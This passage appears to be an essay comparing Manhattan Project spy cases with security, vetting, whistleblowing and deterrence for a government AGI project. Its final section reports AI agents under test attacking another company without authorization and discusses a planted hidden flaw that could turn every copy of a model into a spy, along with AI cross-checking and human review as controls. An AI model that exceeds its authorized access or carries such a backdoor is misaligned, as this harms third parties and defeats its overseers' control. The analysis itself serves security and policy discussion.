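In 1947 the FBI took over investigating atomic workers. The physicist who reviewed Wellerstein's book for Inference needed a "Q clearance" to spend the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos, so the FBI contacted many of his friends and neighbors.

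Supporters of a government project can argue that the wartime failures came from haste and have known remedies. The Joint Committee's staff thought wartime pressure was probably the main reason the spies got in. An AGI project would also have far fewer people to check than the Manhattan Project did. AI companies, by contrast, often hire through social networks with little thought for national security, according to Harris and Harris. They also face legal limits on background checks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest loosening those limits.

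The best reply is that the record after 1946 looks good partly because the staff did not know about some of the spies. Their list left out Hall, Seborer and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet agent. According to the Department of Energy, Maclean was Britain's liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and 1948. He fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, a month after the study came out.

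American vetting may still have improved, but the Soviet Union was also losing its appeal to Western scientists as the Cold War began, so fewer would have volunteered to spy whatever the FBI did. Agencies with strict security have had spies too, including William Weisband at the center that read Soviet cables. A government project with proper vetting would probably be safer than today's companies, but the 1951 study is weak evidence that it could keep spies out.

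### Modern measures against Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

The table lists five measures that a modern project might use, with an assessment of whether each would have stopped the three best-known Los Alamos spies. There were no model weights to copy in 1945, so the row on model weights covers limits on copying documents instead.

| Measure | Fuchs | Hall | Greenglass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper vetting | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |
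| Continuous monitoring | Only if agents followed him off the site | Possibly | Possibly |
| Two-person approval | No | No | No |
| Limits on copying | No, but he would have delivered less | No | No |
| Independent checks of allied staff | Possibly | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Greenglass would have been the easiest to stop. He hid his Communist ties from a routine check, but an investigator who talked to his family's neighbors would probably have heard about them. The Army could also replace a machinist more easily than a physicist, so officials would have had less reason to make an exception for him.

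A deeper check might have turned up Hall's membership in the Young Communist League, but that might not have kept him out, because officials had accepted people with more serious Communist ties. Hall approached the Soviets nearly nine months after he arrived at Los Alamos, so a check at hiring could have found his sympathies but not a plan to spy.

Monitoring could have picked up more warning signs in Hall's case. Sax made an odd trip to New Mexico, and Hall hinted to his roommate, Roy Glauber, that he had told the Russians something. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency began treating every employee as a possible risk after Edward Snowden's leaks, watching for unusual behavior and ordering independent audits. Investigators working this way might have asked Glauber why he suddenly moved out, though he might not have told them.

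Fuchs's behavior would have given such a system very little to detect. The Joint Committee's staff wrote that he and Pontecorvo were known for following security rules scrupulously and for being careful about what they said in front of people without clearance. Agents could have caught Fuchs with Harry Gold in Santa Fe, but only by following a man they had no reason to suspect. An independent American check had a better chance of exposing him, because it might have turned up the Gestapo report that Britain had dismissed.

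Two-person approval would have done little because the three men mostly gave away what they had learned in their work. They wrote reports and drew sketches from memory, which required nobody's approval. Strict control of copies would have kept Moscow from getting some of the technical reports that Fuchs handed over in New York.

These measures would have worked much better if the spies had wanted a file of model weights. Fuchs could not have taken such a file alone if the computer system had blocked large transfers unless a second person approved them. The Los Alamos spies could not have approved one another's requests, because none of them knew the others were spies. Soviet intelligence would have had to introduce two of them and accept that either could then betray the other.

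The 1951 study concluded that choosing trustworthy people mattered most and that physical barriers and document controls were secondary. For model weights, the order may be reversed if the controls work as designed. Sanford Simons, a Los Alamos scientist, left after the war with a small sample of plutonium as a souvenir. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let someone access the company's best model and take a copy. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

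### Why someone might spy on an AI project

The atomic spies acted mainly out of belief in communism. The Soviets paid them little, and Greenglass, who probably cared most about the money, received $850. Soviet officers pressed small sums on their sources partly so they could blackmail them later. No foreign government has a comparable ideological following among Western scientists today, so investigators cannot concentrate on people with one kind of political background.

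Nationalism is a more likely motive now. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took uranium centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands and used them to help Pakistan build a bomb. Money may also matter more in AI than it did at Los Alamos, because researchers at private companies have usually risked a lawsuit or dismissal rather than decades in prison. A government project could impose heavier penalties, which would deter people who spy for money more than people who act on principle.

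A foreign government could also threaten employees or their relatives. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a researcher who visits a hostile country and has to reveal secret work before officials will let him leave. Harris and Harris's sources say that Chinese officials may start by limiting relatives' medical care or careers and can go as far as imprisoning them. One former national security executive told Harris and Harris that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they were about to miss a required check-in. The story is anonymous and secondhand, but it illustrates a problem for vetting, since an investigator can judge someone's loyalty correctly and still not foresee a threat that another government will make years later. The project would need employees to report such threats, and they will do so only if they expect to be helped rather than fired.

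Some insiders may believe that nobody should keep AI secret. The 1951 study found traces of a similar belief among the atomic spies, especially in May's case, where passing on information was seen as continuing the free exchange of ideas among scientists. The idea has more support in AI, where many developers publish their models. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some people think AI systems themselves should be free, and they quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable." Someone with these beliefs would be more likely to post the weights online than give them to one government. Hendrycks and colleagues consider openly releasing the weights the greater danger, because terrorists could then use the model and nobody could recall it.

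Hall's reasoning could also appeal to people who have no foreign ties and no interest in money. He feared what one country might do with a monopoly on the bomb. Harris and Harris hope an American superintelligence project could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over its adversaries. An employee who believed and feared this would have a stronger argument than Hall's, because other countries could eventually break a monopoly on the bomb. Background checks would probably miss this person. The project could weaken the motive by setting more limited aims and letting outsiders check that it kept to them.

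### Foreign-born researchers and Qian Xuesen

The argument for excluding some foreign-born researchers is strongest when the government cannot check their past, as with Fuchs during the war, or cannot protect their relatives. The US government would face both problems with researchers from China.

But Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were Americans, so a project that excludes every foreigner can still employ spies. The bomb project also needed its foreigners. The Joint Committee's staff reported that qualified American scientists almost unanimously believed they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues.

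AI companies depend on foreign researchers at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues say that removing all Chinese nationals from American AI companies at once would send their skills abroad. They also cite a survey in which 60 percent of noncitizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported serious immigration difficulties. Many said these difficulties made them more likely to leave.

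The best-known warning is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on rockets for the US military. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it believed he had been a Communist, which he denied. Officials never proved he had spied. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in the country until 1955, apparently hoping his knowledge would become outdated. He then went to China and led its missile program.

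Qian might have gone back to China anyway, since he had started to arrange a trip home soon after losing his clearance. Even so, the government gave a rival someone who could train engineers, choose which problems to work on and recognize a bad idea early, and spies have trouble stealing those abilities.

Qian's case is no reason to ignore evidence against a researcher. Groves's officials admitted Fuchs after asking too few questions, while those who dealt with Qian acted on too little proof. A project could reduce the risk of both mistakes by investigating individuals instead of rejecting a whole nationality. If it had doubts about some people, it could also give them useful work away from its main secrets, so that they have a reason to stay.

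### Planning for a rival that already knows

On July 24, 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new bomb far more destructive than any other. Stalin replied only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, assumed that the secret was safe, so he concluded that Stalin had not understood how important the bomb was and expected him to ask about it the next day. But Stalin's spies had been reporting on the work since 1941, and Fuchs had handed over a description of the plutonium bomb the month before.

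The Department of Energy's historians doubt that anyone could have kept the spies out. If they are right, a government should make only plans that would work even if its rival knew about the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival could discover a large AGI project without spies, because satellites could see the data center. They predict that a country would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner lasting dominance, so they do not expect China to wait for the United States to finish and then accept its terms. A saboteur could begin by bribing or threatening insiders to damage the model, then move on to cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

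They therefore think it would be a mistake to attempt RAND's highest level of security, which could keep out a superpower. It would take years, drive away foreign researchers and alarm the country it was meant to exclude. They would settle for stopping well-funded terrorists and employees who might release the weights on principle. They also want rival governments to be able to inspect each other's data centers, so that neither has to guess whether the other is building something dangerous.

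The atomic spy cases support only part of this argument. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project and copied its work, but there is no known Soviet attempt to sabotage it. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were allies, and Stalin did not yet see the bomb as urgent. A rival that expected AGI to give another country permanent control might attempt sabotage.

Deterrence could also fail, because each government would have to judge how close the other was to a dangerous model and might attack too early or too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. It also cites critics of the deterrence argument, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes he thought the scheme needed before it could work.

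Letting rivals see each other's progress may be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers take more risks when they know how far along their competitors are. Another model, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that a developer far behind a hostile leader may also cut corners, because it sees no other way to win. Inspections that calm some rivals could therefore make others rush.

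The strongest reply is that a rival can know about a project without having its model. Satellite pictures of a data center would not let China run the weights inside, and even a delay of several months might justify protecting them. Harris and Harris think the United States has no real lead until it secures its AI companies. But they also recommend that it have far more computing power for running models than any rival, so that it would stay ahead even if someone stole a model.

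### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Richard Feynman said in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that secrecy nearly caused a serious accident at Oak Ridge. Too much enriched uranium in one place can start an accidental chain reaction. It takes less uranium when it is dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers, who did not know what they were making, moving containers of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were safe, but nobody had told them about the effect of water.

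Oppenheimer had Segrè inspect the whole plant while theorists at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium people could safely keep together. Feynman then went to explain the danger and found it was worse than Segrè had reported. Oppenheimer had told him that if the officers objected to discussing physics, he should say Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the problem. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes' thought. The engineers then changed how the plant handled and stored its uranium.

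Feynman liked a good story and was telling this one 30 years later, so he may have embellished the conversations. But the basic problem was an ordinary result of compartmentalization, because the officers who decided what the workers needed to know were unaware of the danger.

An AGI project could make the same mistake. One team might find that a model behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere, while another team is preparing to give it control of important equipment. If a manager decides that the second team does not need the finding, nobody on that team will know to object. Such an accident could harm the country running the project even if no spy were involved.

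### How secrecy lasts and whom it keeps out

Secrecy also outlasted its original reason. The American project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany decided against a crash program in 1942. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after hearing that the Germans were not building a bomb. The project and its secrecy continued, and after the war the government made many of the wartime rules permanent. Wellerstein warns scientists in other fields that such controls are hard to remove once a government has introduced them.

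Some of the later controls protected very little. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* destroy several thousand copies of an issue in which Hans Bethe discussed the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had carefully left out secrets, but the commission thought it revealing that someone of his standing had written about the subject at all. In 1957 the Inference reviewer needed his clearance to hear a talk on fusion power at Los Alamos. About a year later, American, British and Soviet scientists presented such work openly in Geneva, and he thought the Americans had more to learn from the Russians than to teach them.

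During the war, secrecy also kept out people who should have been supervising the project. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was investigating military spending when Secretary of War Stimson asked him to leave the Hanford plant alone, and Truman agreed. He did not get a full briefing on the bomb until April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president, and he had to decide about using it that summer. Harris and Harris worry that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that existing checks on government were not designed for. A president who learned about such a system as late as Truman learned about the bomb would be poorly placed to control it.

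The best reply to these examples is that a project can keep some things secret without keeping everything secret. Los Alamos let its scientists talk freely inside the fence, and Oak Ridge became safer once the officers allowed one hazard to be explained. An AGI project could lock up its weights but share its safety findings with every team, and let cleared outside inspectors see all of it. Publishing everything would be worse, since nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release.

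This reply is convincing only if someone can overrule the project's own managers about what to share. Oppenheimer had that influence at Oak Ridge because the Army could not build the bomb without Los Alamos. A safety inspector would need similar power from the start.

### Spies and whistleblowers

A spy secretly gives information to a foreign government, while a whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can stop it, such as an inspector or a member of Congress. Hall believed he was preventing a disaster, but he told only the Soviets and did nothing to change American policy.

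Leo Szilard tried a lawful route in July 1945, when he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been offered terms and refused to surrender. They kept the secret and sent the petition through the Army, so the people they were objecting to controlled whether it reached him. The Army held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima.

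Some cases, such as Snowden's, are harder to classify. He gave documents to journalists because he wanted Americans to know about government surveillance, but foreign intelligence services could also read whatever the journalists published. Security officers therefore have good reason to want complaints to stay inside secure channels, but employees will use those channels only if they believe someone will listen.

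Whistleblowers can also help protect a project from spies. Researchers told Harris and Harris that executives at some AI companies had dismissed warnings about weak security, and one former researcher said companies were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris want officials to be able to speak directly to technical staff without going through company managers.

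A government-run project would need a different arrangement, because the government would be the employer. Its staff would need a way to take complaints to someone outside the project. A 1998 law already lets intelligence employees reach the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, and an AGI project could copy that process. It would probably not have stopped Hall, who trusted the Soviet Union more than his own government, but it might help someone who shares his fear of a monopoly and would prefer to warn Congress.

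### When AI agents do the research

If AI takes over much of the research, fewer people may need to know the project's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine copying an AI researcher 10,000 times, each copy working about 100 times as fast as a person. At most a few hundred people might supervise all of them. The project could then investigate every supervisor thoroughly, which the Army failed to do with the few hundred people who knew its most important secrets. But each supervisor would know more than a typical researcher does now, so a rival would gain more by recruiting one.

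The AI agents would also need access to code, research results and perhaps the weights. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without authorization. OpenAI described the attack the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Background checks do not work on an AI agent, because it has no neighbors to interview or family for a foreign government to threaten. In some ways it is easier to supervise than a person, because the project can test it thousands of times, record everything it does and cut off its access at once.

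Copies of one model are likely to share its faults. A former Mossad officer told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superintelligence with a hidden flaw that let China or Russia control it. A rival that planted such a flaw could turn every copy into a spy at once, whereas Soviet intelligence had to find Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass one by one. Two-person approval would offer little protection if both approvals came from copies of the same model.

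The project would need people or different models to check important requests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest isolating AI researchers from outside networks, having AIs inspect one another's work and keeping human review as a last defense. They acknowledge that thorough human review would slow the work to human speed. A project racing China would be under strong pressure to skip that review, much as Groves made exceptions to his own security rules when they threatened to delay the bomb.
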